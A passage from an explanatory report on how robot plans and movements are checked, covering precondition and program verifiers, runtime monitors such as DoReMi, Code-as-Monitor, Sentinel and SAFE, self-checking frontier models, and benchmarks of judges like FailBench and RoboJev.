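Other trained verifiers check the arm movements themselves. *VeriSpace* (2026) scores candidate movements on their geometry and on whether they bring the task closer to completion. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) also rewords the instruction in several ways and picks the best pairing of wording and movement. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a movement sequence the robot should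 carry out before it chooses again, because only the beginning may be sound. These verifiers can be much faster than a general-purpose model. The one in *Pre-VLA* (2026) takes about 184 milliseconds per candidate.

### Checking whether a step can start

A precondition is something that must be true before an action can work. The gripper must be empty before it picks up the apple, and it must be holding the apple before it can put it in the bowl. *SAGE* (2026) uses this idea to define a valid plan:

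```
A plan a1, a2, ..., aT is valid if, for every step t,
pre(at) holds in the state left by steps 1 to t−1.
```

Here `pre(at)` is the precondition of step `at`. The software starts from a description of the scene, checks the first action's precondition, updates the description as if the action had worked, and moves on to the next action. If the bowl is in a closed cupboard, the plan "pick up apple, put apple in bowl" fails at the second step, and the planner has to add a step that opens the cupboard. Preconditions describe what an action needs in order to work, whereas the temporal-logic rules described earlier describe what a person has forbidden. A plan can satisfy every precondition and still be wrong, for example if it puts the pear in the bowl instead of the apple.

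Writing preconditions by hand is laborious, and a description of the scene made at the start can be out of date within a few steps. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses past successes to learn what a suitable scene looks like. Before each step, the robot builds a graph of the objects in view and compares it with graphs stored from just before the same step succeeded in the past. If one is similar enough, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, GPT-4o reads the graphs and decides whether the scene is suitable. If it is, the robot stores the new graph and continues. If not, GPT-4o explains the problem and writes a corrected plan.

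The similarity score is the average of three parts:

```
S_node  = total similarity of matched objects / number of different objects
S_edge  = number of matching relations / number of different relations
S_struc = 1 − (average difference in links per matched object) / D
```

Suppose the stored graph has an apple and a bowl on a table, and the current scene also has a pear in the bowl. Three of the four objects match, so `S_node` is 0.75, and two of the three relations match, so `S_edge` is 0.67. The bowl now has two links instead of one. If the scaling constant `D` is 3, the most links any of four objects could have, `S_struc` is 0.89. The average of the three scores is 0.77, below the threshold of 0.85 in the main experiments, so GPT-4o has to decide whether the pear is a problem.

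The score treats every object alike, which could cause errors in a cluttered scene. An irrelevant spoon on the table would lower the score about as much as the pear in the bowl. If the table held 19 objects, adding one pear to the bowl would leave the score near 0.97, and the robot would go ahead without querying GPT-4o. The method therefore depends on the graph leaving out most objects that are irrelevant to the step.

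In simulation, Yu and colleagues tested the method on the 100 failure scenarios from REFLECT and on 150 of their own:

| Method | REFLECT scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-graph check before each step | 72% | 79% |
| REFLECT, adapted to check after each step | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4o with images before each step | 47% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with images before each step | 45% | 46% |

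Checking beforehand also saved time because the robot had fewer mistakes to undo. On the new scenarios, the average run took 143 seconds, compared with 169 seconds when the robot checked after each step.

The benefit of the graph was less clear on 30 recordings of real failures. GPT-4o detected 57% of the failures from images and 77% from scene graphs. With a list of the objects present, it detected 80% from images and 83% from scene graphs, a difference of one recording. Much of the graph's advantage for detection may therefore come from identifying which objects are present.

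All of these test cases were failures, so the results don't show how often the method would interrupt a run that was going well. A false approval could also have lasting effects. If GPT-4o wrongly accepts a scene with a dirty bowl, the robot stores it as an example of a suitable scene and then accepts similar scenes without another check.

### Checking a robot's program

Some robots receive their plan as a computer program written by a language model. Ordinary software can check a program much more strictly than a judge can check a sentence. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small language for this purpose and a system, VeBot, that checks each program in four ways.

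| Check | Question | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Are all the words and numbers valid? | `set_grip 0.8.5;` has two decimal points |
| Syntactic | Is each command complete? | `goto 1,4;` lacks the direction to face |
| Semantic | Do the commands make sense in this order? | `goto 1,4,90;` comes before `slam;`, which starts the mapping |
| Runtime | Can the robot do this here and now? | `grasp "apple";` when the apple is out of reach |

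The first three checks need only the program. If the program fails one, the language model receives the line number and the cause, and tries again. The runtime check uses the robot's map and cameras to look for collisions, unreachable places and objects beyond the arm's reach.

The map is often incomplete at the start. If a command would send the robot into an area it hasn't seen, the system first sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known map, updates the map from there and checks the command again. Nie, Wang and colleagues leave unexpected changes during a movement to future work, so the robot still needs monitoring while it moves, even if the command was checked beforehand.

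VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated tasks with each of five language models, while three other methods stayed below 60%. On 15 tasks with a real robot, it succeeded on 80% with the small Qwen-8B and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 33% and 53% for the best alternative. Nie and colleagues had the other methods write ordinary Python, so some of VeBot's advantage may come from its simpler language rather than its checks.

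In these figures, a program counts as successful if it ran without an error or a runtime failure after at most five rounds of repair, even if it didn't do what the person asked. Seven of the simulated tasks used vague instructions such as "I am thirsty". For that instruction, a program that drove the robot to the kitchen and safely picked up an apple would have counted as a success.

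## Checking while the robot is working

A robot can start with a sound plan and an apple within reach, and still drop the apple on the way to the bowl. A check during the run can catch this soon after it happens, before the arm opens an empty gripper over the bowl. Such a check runs as a loop:

1. **Observe.** The software collects new images or sensor readings.
2. **Test.** A monitor, which is a judge that works during the run, compares them with the constraints. These are criteria for the current step, such as "the apple is in the gripper" while the arm carries it.
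3. **Respond.** If the constraints hold, the robot continues. If they don't, it retries the step, makes a new plan or stops.

The right response depends on what went wrong. If the apple slipped out and is beside the gripper, the robot only needs to pick it up again. If someone has taken the bowl away, retrying won't help, so the robot needs to make a new plan or ask a person.

### How late a warning can come

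If a failure begins just after the camera takes an image, the monitor can't detect it until the next image, and then it needs time to answer. The longest delay is therefore the interval between checks plus the answer time. The arm also needs a moment to stop, which this invented example ignores:

| What happens | Image every 0.2 s, answer in 0.1 s (delay up to 0.3 s) | Image every 1 s, answer in 1 s (delay up to 2 s) | Image every 15 s, answer in 14 s (delay up to 29 s) |
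|---|---|---|---|
| The apple starts to slip and falls 0.5 s later | In time | Can be too late | Too late |
| The arm turns towards the pear and grasps it 3 s later | In time | In time | Too late |
| The arm freezes with 60 s left for the task | In time | In time | In time |

A slow monitor is therefore still useful for a robot that is stuck, but it can't save a falling apple.

Checking more often shortens the delay but gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its checks, and these errors are independent. With a check every 0.2 seconds, a 20-second run has 100 checks, and 63% of good runs would have at least one false alarm. With one check per second, 18% would. Errors on nearly identical images are rarely independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. A developer can also reduce false alarms by requiring three violations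 in a row before the robot reacts, but with checks every 0.2 seconds, this adds 0.4 seconds to the delay.

### Constraints written with the plan

In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the constraints along with the plan. For each step, the model picks one of the robot's skills, such as "go to the table", and writes what must stay true during it, such as "robot holds box". While the robot moves, a VLM called BLIP-2 receives an image every 0.2 seconds and answers yes or no for each constraint, taking less than 0.1 seconds per answer. At the first "no", the robot abandons the step, and the language model uses a description of the violation to plan again. On a real humanoid robot, the models ran in the cloud and exchanged data with the robot only once per second.

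The list of constraints can grow as the task advances. In one example, the robot has to stack a red block on a brown one and then a green block on the red one. While it places the green block, the red block must still be on the brown one. The monitor detects that it isn't, so the robot goes back and places the red block again. A monitor that checked only the current step might have missed that the red block was out of place.

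Guo and colleagues disturbed the robots on purpose, for example by making them drop things at random. These are the success rates in simulation at the highest level of disturbance:

| Task | No checks | Same VLM, after each step | DoReMi, during each step | Perfect information, after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks in order | 21% | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| Walk past obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
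| Carry a box | 42% | 46% | 94% | 96% |
| Collect food | 18% | 21% | 37% | 96% |

The obstacle task shows most clearly why timing matters. Perfect information after each step was no better than no checks, presumably because the robot had already hit the obstacle by then. In the box task, the robot succeeded about as often with this information as with DoReMi, but runs took 61 seconds on average, compared with 37 for a version of DoReMi with a fine-tuned VLM. A robot that checks only at the end of a step walks to its destination before it turns back for the box.

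The VLM was the weak point in the food task, which had more objects in view. On a sample of images from that task, its balanced accuracy was 0.75. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 128 image-text pairs, which raised its balanced accuracy to 0.96 and the task's success rate from 37% to 91%. The VLM apparently has to be right nearly every time because it answers several times a second.

A constraint also needs a start time. The stacking example lists "the robot is holding red block" under the step where the robot picks up that block. This can't be true until the robot has grasped the block, so a monitor that checked it from the start of the step would abort every attempt.

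### Constraints as code over tracked points

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, separate constraints that must hold during a step from those that must hold at its end. They also take the VLM out of the fast part of the loop. At the start of each step, GPT-4o writes the constraints, and a second model finds the parts of the scene that matter for each one. Software reduces these parts to a few points, lines or surfaces in three dimensions and draws them on the camera images. GPT-4o then uses the marked images to write a short program that tests the constraints. For a robot that has to carry the bowl, with the apple in it, to the sink, the program might test these conditions:

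```
during   angle between the bowl's rim and the table   at most 15°
during   distance from the apple to the bowl          at most 6 cm
at end   distance from the bowl to the sink           at most 5 cm
```

A tracking model follows the points while the robot moves, and the program recalculates the distances and angles without another call to GPT-4o. If a condition fails, the program returns "false" with a reason, the robot stops, and GPT-4o uses the reason to plan the next step. The limit on the angle can prevent a failure, because the robot can level the bowl before the apple rolls out, whereas the limit on the apple's distance can only detect that the apple has already left.

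Exact geometry helped most where a VLM would have had to count or estimate an angle. When a simulated robot had to sweep half of a pile of blocks into an area and then stop, it succeeded in 75% of attempts with Code-as-Monitor and 17% with DoReMi. On a tea-pouring task, the policy succeeded in 7 of 40 attempts on its own, in 16 of 40 with Code-as-Monitor, and never with DoReMi. Zhou, Su and colleagues attribute DoReMi's failures to misjudgements, since the tilt of a teapot is hard to see in a single image. On two other tasks in the same simulator, Code-as-Monitor used about half as many tokens as DoReMi.

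When a person moved or removed an object while a real robot hand was trying to pick it up and place it, the hand succeeded about 20 percentage points more often with the new monitor than with DoReMi. On a longer task, clearing everything except toy animals from a crowded table, the hand succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the new monitor and 1 of 10 with DoReMi. It succeeded in 2 of 10 when the software tracked whole objects or parts instead of the simplified points and surfaces.

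These comparisons probably favour Code-as-Monitor somewhat, because Zhou, Su and colleagues chose disturbances that changed the positions of points, lines and surfaces, which their monitor measures. They also reported whether the robot finished its task but not how often the monitor was right, so we can't tell from the results whether a failed attempt followed a missed violation or a false alarm.

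The method can't detect much that doesn't move. A gripper that pulls on a drawer in the wrong direction may not move it, and a program that tracks the handle of a tap can't detect that water is still running. The method also depends on good views of the scene. With one camera instead of two, success at putting a book on a shelf fell from 65% to 40%. Limits such as the 15° in the example come from a list that people wrote for common tasks, or from GPT-4o for unfamiliar ones. Zhou, Su and colleagues leave the effect of a poorly chosen limit to future work.

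### When someone changes the scene

Some changes aren't caused by the robot's own movements. While the arm is reaching for the apple, a person might put a second bowl on the table, take the apple away, or lift out an apple the robot has already put in the bowl. *LangPert* (Yin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested additions, removals and displacements like these in simulated tasks with blocks, bowls and boxes.

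Their monitor runs at the end of each step. A fine-tuned VLM receives four frames from a camera in front of the robot and four from one above the table, and outputs whether the step succeeded and whether anything else changed. A language model then checks whether the task is still possible, whether earlier progress is intact, and whether the change will cause trouble later. The monitor should alert the user if someone has removed the only apple, but let the robot carry on if someone has removed a spoon.

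The three questions made the largest difference to these alerts. On a task of matching blocks to bowls, the planner correctly raised an alert in 92 of 100 cases where someone removed a necessary object, and wrongly raised one in 12 of 100 cases where the removed object was irrelevant. When the planner received the same reports from the VLM but skipped the questions and went straight to a new plan, it raised correct alerts in 67 cases and false ones in 61, almost regardless of which object was missing.

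Displacements were harder because the robot had to work out which steps to repeat. On the stacking task, where the robot also dropped objects at random, the questions raised success from 52% to 61%. With perfect reports in place of the VLM's, success was 77%, so perception errors still lowered success considerably. Accurate positions alone weren't enough. A planner that received the exact layout before and after each step, but had to infer what had happened, succeeded in 24% of runs.

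Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM is weak at counting and at complex spatial arrangements. In their tests, the robot is also supposed to throw a new object in a bin if it resembles one that the task needs. This wouldn't suit every kitchen, since someone who had just put down a second bowl for the pears might prefer the robot to ask.

### Erratic movements and lack of progress

All of these monitors judge the scene from outside the policy. The policy's own output can also give a warning, without any call to a VLM. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes *Sentinel*, a system that combines the two approaches.

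Many policies predict a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning, and then predict again. Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements and carries out 8. Its next prediction overlaps with the last 8 movements of the old one, so software can compare the two predictions where they overlap. They should mostly match if the policy is working well. If they keep switching between passing the bowl on the left and on the right, the robot may well hit it.

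Two single predictions can differ by chance, because these policies choose among several good movements at random. Agia and colleagues therefore draw a batch of predictions each time and measure the distance between the two batches. The score is the total of these distances so far:

```
score(t) = D(batch 1, batch 2) + D(batch 2, batch 3) + ... up to time t
```

Here `D` compares only the movements that overlap. If the first three distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. If they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 1.4, and a monitor with a threshold of 1.0 would raise the alarm.

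To set the threshold, Agia and colleagues record successful runs, compute each one's final score and take the 95th percentile. If new runs come from the same conditions, at most about 5% of successful ones should cause a false alarm. This requires no recordings of failures, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. Ten runs would be too few for the 5% limit, because even with the threshold at their highest score, the next successful run would have up to a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of exceeding it.

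A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example when the arm moves smoothly to the pear or stops halfway and stays there. For these cases, a VLM receives the video so far, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a lack of progress usually develops slowly and rarely needs an instant reaction.

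In simulation, two mobile robots had to close a box whose size differed from those in training. This difference mostly led to erratic movements. The statistical check caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. GPT-4o caught 69%, with false alarms in 5%. Given a single image instead of a video, GPT-4o labelled every run a failure. In tests where the main problem was lack of progress, the statistical check caught only 44% of failures, but combining it with GPT-4o caught 93%.

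In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, ten runs failed and ten succeeded. The statistical check caught eight failures with one false alarm, the VLM caught nine with none, and the combination caught all ten with one false alarm. Because either check can stop the robot, their false alarms add up unless they occur on the same runs.

### Reading the policy's internal signals

A VLA computes thousands of numbers, its internal state, on the way from an image to a movement. *SAFE* (2025) uses this internal state to estimate whether a run is failing. It found that in one VLA, π0-FAST, the internal states from failing runs tended to fall in the same region, even when the tasks were different. For example, when the robot dropped a pot partway through a run, the internal state moved into that region.

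The detector is a small network of one or two layers. It learns from successful and failed runs, and each run needs only one label for its final outcome. In one version, the network produces a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the sum so far. The score therefore rises in every run, including good ones, so the threshold has to rise too:

```
threshold(t) = average score of successful runs at time t + margin(t)
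```

Suppose successful runs have an average score of 1.2 after five seconds, with a margin of 0.5, and 1.8 after ten seconds, with a margin of 0.7. Adding the margins gives thresholds of 1.7 and 2.5, so a score of 2.0 raises the alarm at five seconds but not at ten. As in Sentinel, the margin is calculated from successful runs and limits the share of them that cause a false alarm. That limit depends on new runs resembling the ones used for calibration, which is doubtful for a new task.

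The detector's average AUROC was 0.78 on simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Its averages for individual policies and benchmarks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The detector is far from reliable, but it adds less than a millisecond per prediction and could raise the alarm early in a run. It reacted to missed grasps, unstable movements, objects that slipped from the gripper and a policy that froze.

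Using the policy's internal numbers makes the detector fast but ties it to that policy. A number that tends to rise during failures in π0 has no counterpart in OpenVLA, so each policy needs its own recorded runs and its own detector. Further training of the same policy could also change what its internal numbers mean. The developer also needs access to those numbers, whereas an external VLM needs only a camera. *SAFE* leaves open whether a detector trained in simulation would work on a real robot, or whether a detector trained on one type of robot would work on another.

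An internal signal may also miss a confident misunderstanding. If the policy mistakes the pear for the apple and carries it smoothly to the bowl, its internal state may look much like that of a successful run. *SAFE* doesn't report results for this kind of failure separately. A monitor that receives the instruction and an image of the pear at least has the evidence to catch the error.

Newer work reduces the need for recorded failures. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reads the internal signals of π0.5 and reports detecting failures about as well as, or better than, VLM-based monitors, without training on failure data. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of a proposed movement before the robot carries it out.

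### Following progress on video

General-purpose monitors have also become much faster since GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model that watches a continuous video stream, plans the steps and passes each one to a replaceable VLA. In November 2026, Google introduced a newer VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls Google's most capable yet.

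Google measured two abilities that matter for the loop. The first is classifying the robot's progress into five brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Gemini Robotics ER 2 chose the correct bracket 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and outperformed earlier Google models and competing frontier models. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the model is still often wrong. Even a correct bracket may not show whether the robot has finished, because 80–100% could describe both an apple held just above the bowl and an apple at rest in it.

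The other ability is to find the moment when something happens, such as when a cup is full. The model's accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of a second rarely matters when a robot is putting an apple in a bowl, but a robot that poured coffee at 50 millilitres per second and stopped 0.96 seconds late would pour 48 millilitres too much. Hansen and Xu say that much larger models are about as accurate, but that theirs is four times as fast and answers in under a second.

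In the example prompts on Google's *Video understanding* page, the model returns either a progress bracket for the last frame or the time in seconds when the task was completed. If the task isn't complete, it should return "null" instead of a time. A robot that has to decide whether to start its next job should use the completion-time prompt, since the progress bracket is too coarse.

Hansen and Xu also report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear. That is a useful extra precaution, but can't replace a dedicated safety system. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

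### When the acting model checks itself

The model that chooses the robot's movements can also check their results. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with four frontier models on the RoboColiseum benchmark. With each action, the model writes a prediction of the result, such as "the apple is between the fingers and off the table". After the robot carries out a limited number of movements, the model receives new images and measurements, compares them with its prediction, and decides whether to continue, correct the action or declare the task complete.

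Part of that feedback is a summary of how the robot's actual movement differed from the requested one. Huang and colleagues removed this summary for GPT-6 Astra on ten tasks but kept the images and the robot's measured position. The model then completed eight tasks instead of nine, which could easily be chance. The effect was clearer in the number of decisions, which rose from 17 to 36 per task on average. The average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. Without the summary, the model was less able to detect whether an action had worked and often repeated attempts without correcting the error.

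Memory seemed to matter even more, though the test was smaller. With a record of its earlier actions, the model put a block in a box in all four layouts. Without the record, it succeeded in only two. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept attempting the same placement. A self-check with no memory of earlier attempts can correctly detect that the block is not yet in the box but never lead the robot to try something different.

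These checks are also slow. Each task takes 33 minutes and 17 decisions, so the robot gets a new decision about once every two minutes. That is fast enough to correct a bad grasp on a stationary block, but far too slow to stop a rolling apple from falling to the floor.

A more basic weakness is that one mistake can affect both the action and the check. If the model mistakes the pear for the apple, it can direct the robot to grasp the pear, then see "the apple" between the fingers and conclude that the action worked. Poor images can also harm both. When Huang and colleagues added noise, blocked lenses and missing frames, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on following instructions fell from 0.96 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.76. These scores measure control, not checking, but a model that can't locate the apple well enough to grasp it will probably also struggle to tell whether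 the robot is holding it.

The model can also write a check that is too easy to pass. For example, "The gripper is near the apple" may come true without bringing the task closer to completion. As with SEAL, DoReMi's separate VLM can't detect that the planner misread the instruction, because it checks only the constraints the planner wrote.

RoboColiseum keeps this weakness out of its scores by using its own tests, not the model's report, to decide whether a task succeeded. In the real-robot trials, people judged the results. A robot at work has neither these tests nor human judges, but its developer can still make the check more independent by giving a separate monitor the person's original instruction instead of the robot's plan, and a camera or sensor that the policy doesn't use.

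## How accurate model judges are on finished attempts

A judge of a finished run has the whole recording and no deadline, so it should do better than a monitor that watches the robot as it moves. Three tests from autumn 2026 produced very different results. In September, the best judge on the FailBench benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 77%. In October, the open judge RoboJev reached 95% on one set of recordings and 78% on another. In November, the best judge on the RoboGrade benchmark reached 90%.

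### Thirteen judges on fourteen sources

Developers usually test a failure detector on recordings from a single project, with one kind of robot and one way of producing failures, so a detector can score well by learning that project's quirks. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to test judges more widely. It has 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 are failures and 1,021 are successes. They come from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two with simulated ones, and were labeled by whoever made the original recordings. About three quarters of the failures were unplanned. In most of the others, a person made a mistake on purpose or a researcher altered a successful run afterwards.

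Each judge received the instruction and the recording and answered whether the attempt had succeeded. Judges that couldn't take video received 32 evenly spaced frames. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. The table also shows scores for two individual sources, one of simple tabletop tasks, such as putting a cube in a box, and one of assembly tasks.

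| Judge | Type | Mean over 13 sources | Simple tabletop tasks | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
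| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Trained for robotics | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Trained for robotics | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General-purpose | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

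Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. It isn't a clear winner, because Gemma-4-31B leads by 0.76 to 0.74 when every attempt counts equally. On the source that contains only failures, Gemma caught 73% of them and Gemini 3 Flash caught 40%. The panel included none of the frontier models of autumn 2026, so 0.77 isn't the best a judge can do now.

The benchmark also covers a narrow range of robots. Every source uses arms with two-fingered grippers at a tabletop, and only 98 attempts involve two arms. There are no humanoids, robots that drive around, or hands with several fingers. A judge that can tell whether a gripper is holding an apple might do worse when five fingers hide most of it. Simulation seems to be a reasonable substitute for real attempts when choosing a judge. The 13 judges ranked almost identically on the real and simulated sources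 (rank correlation 0.95), although their scores were closer together in simulation, which could hide a real difference between two judges.

### Visible movement and physical contact

The two individual sources in the table show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the task. Seven of the 13 judges scored above 0.80 on the simple tabletop tasks, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute this to the evidence that each task requires. It is easy to see that an object has moved from one place to another, but judging whether a peg is fully in its hole or the gripper has closed on a part may depend on a few dozen pixels. In the apple task, the judge can tell whether the apple is in the bowl mostly from its movement, but has to judge contact to tell whether the gripper has let go.

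The assembly recordings show people remotely operating a robot arm to put parts together and take them apart on a standard test board. The set has only 64 failures and 60 successes, so luck alone could move a judge's score by about nine points in either direction. Even the best judge is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing. In a later run, Gemma scored 0.61 on the same recordings with the images unchanged.

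The low scores are better established than the explanation for them. Nobody labelled the attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them, so the contrast between movement and contact is based on these scores and an informal look at some of the errors. Navasardyan and colleagues mention two other possible explanations, that judges need knowledge of this board or that the parts are too small.

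### Why voting gained so little

A majority vote among the three strongest judges scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best single judge in that comparison, which scored 0.76. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55, lower than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

The majority vote gained only two points because the same attempts tended to be difficult for all three judges. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 83% of the time. The judges often made different mistakes, but their errors still overlapped more than independent errors would. On average, both judges in a pair were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma, this shared-error rate was 27%, while independent errors at their levels of accuracy would have given about 14%.

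### Why specialists lost to their base models

FailBench includes five models that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Every one of them scored below all the general-purpose models except the smallest. They also scored below the models they started from when both received the same prompts and images:

| Specialist | Base model | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
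| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The average gaps for Guardian and FailSense are too small to mean much, but Guardian's gap varies widely by source. On the two sources its developers released, it scored 0.85 and 0.74, while its base model scored 0.56 and 0.58. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.60 and the base model 0.64. Its training evidently helped on its developers' two sources but made it somewhat worse on the others overall.

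RoboFAC-7B did worse than its base model even on real recordings from its own project (0.53 against 0.68). In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained it only on simulated recordings, drawn from a collection with 8,960 failures and 1,160 successes. Five of their eight question types, such as what caused the error or how to correct it, make sense only if the robot failed. A model trained this way could easily learn that "failure" is nearly always the right answer.

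This habit can still produce a respectable accuracy figure. On FailBench's 60 recordings from the project, half of them successes, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but only 2 of the 30 successes. Its recall was 1.000 for failures and 0.067 for successes, so its balanced accuracy was 0.53. The set behind its published figure has 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same two recalls, its accuracy on that set would be:

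```
failures labelled correctly     960 × 1.000  =  960
successes labelled correctly    244 × 0.067  ≈   16
accuracy                        (960 + 16) / 1,204  ≈  0.81
```

The published accuracy is 80.6% on a set where 79.7% of the attempts are failures, so always answering "failure" would score almost as well. The ViFailback test set is more lopsided, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Always answering "failure" would score 89% there, one point less than the published result for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

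Ye and colleagues designed RoboFAC-7B mainly to suggest corrections, and it can still be useful for that. They acknowledged that general-purpose models were slightly better at detecting failures in real recordings. With RoboFAC-7B's advice on how to move, a real arm completed 61% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with 56% with GPT-4o's advice and 48% with no advice. The software requested advice at a fixed point in the run, so the model didn't have to decide whether anything had gone wrong.

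Specialist training can also work. In *FLORA*, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on a mixture of public, licensed and in-house data to create a judge called Flora-Rewarder. On 2,831 attempts that people had graded from 1 to 5, its average error was 0.40 points, compared with 0.85 for its base model and 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra. It also ranked attempts by quality much better than its base model. Flora-Rewarder is larger and newer than the specialists in FailBench, so the variety of its training data may be only part of the reason it did well.

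### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar recordings

Chen tested RoboJev and several frontier models on three test sets. The first has 268 runs of the SO-101, a low-cost arm, and RoboJev had trained on other recording sessions from the same setup. The second has the 459 runs from setups that were not in RoboJev's robot training. The third has the 135 public clips with clear outcomes.

| Judge | Frames from main camera | Familiar SO-101 setup | Unfamiliar setups | AUROC, unfamiliar setups | Clear public clips |
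|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 | 93.3% |
| RoboJev's base model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 0.869 | 92.6% |

The percentages for the two larger sets are balanced accuracy, and those for the public clips are plain accuracy. On the public clips, a single verdict changes a judge's score by 0.7 percentage points, so the five judges are practically tied. RoboJev's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the SO-101 could also be chance, but its lead over its own base model is probably real. Much of its lead over the base model seems to come from having been trained on the tasks. On 80 runs of two tasks that Chen had kept out of the robot training, RoboJev scored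 92.5% and its base model 91.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%.

The robot training did not help RoboJev on unfamiliar setups. It did less harm than the training of several FailBench specialists, possibly because Chen penalised RoboJev for answering too differently from its base model on some of the data. A version trained without this penalty had an AUROC of 0.847 on unfamiliar setups, compared with 0.890 for the released version. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

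The comparison with frontier models is uneven because they received four frames from one camera, while RoboJev received ten and, on the SO-101, also the final view from two other cameras. On unfamiliar setups, the base model's balanced accuracy was 2 points higher with ten frames than with four, and a similar gain would have put GPT-6 Astra ahead of RoboJev.

Balanced accuracy also depends on the fixed threshold. Every judge returned a probability, and Chen counted 0.5 or higher as a success. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same AUROC on unfamiliar setups, so the four-point gap in their balanced accuracy reflects where 0.5 fell among their scores more than how well they could tell success from failure. The effect is even clearer for Robometer-4B, a smaller model that scores robot videos, which had an AUROC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8%.

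RoboJev's calibration also varied between setups. Chen grouped runs with similar scores, compared each group's average score with its actual success rate, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. This calibration error was 0.032 on the SO-101 and 0.148 on unfamiliar setups, where the scores were often too low. For example, runs that scored about 0.6 might have succeeded three quarters of the time. The error was only 0.027 on the clear public clips, so a new source doesn't always make calibration worse.

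RoboJev's own results are somewhat less independent than they look, for two reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 10,216 of its 52,598 training recordings, so RoboJev may have learned some of their mistakes. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, which could have influenced choices in its favour.

### Grading more than success

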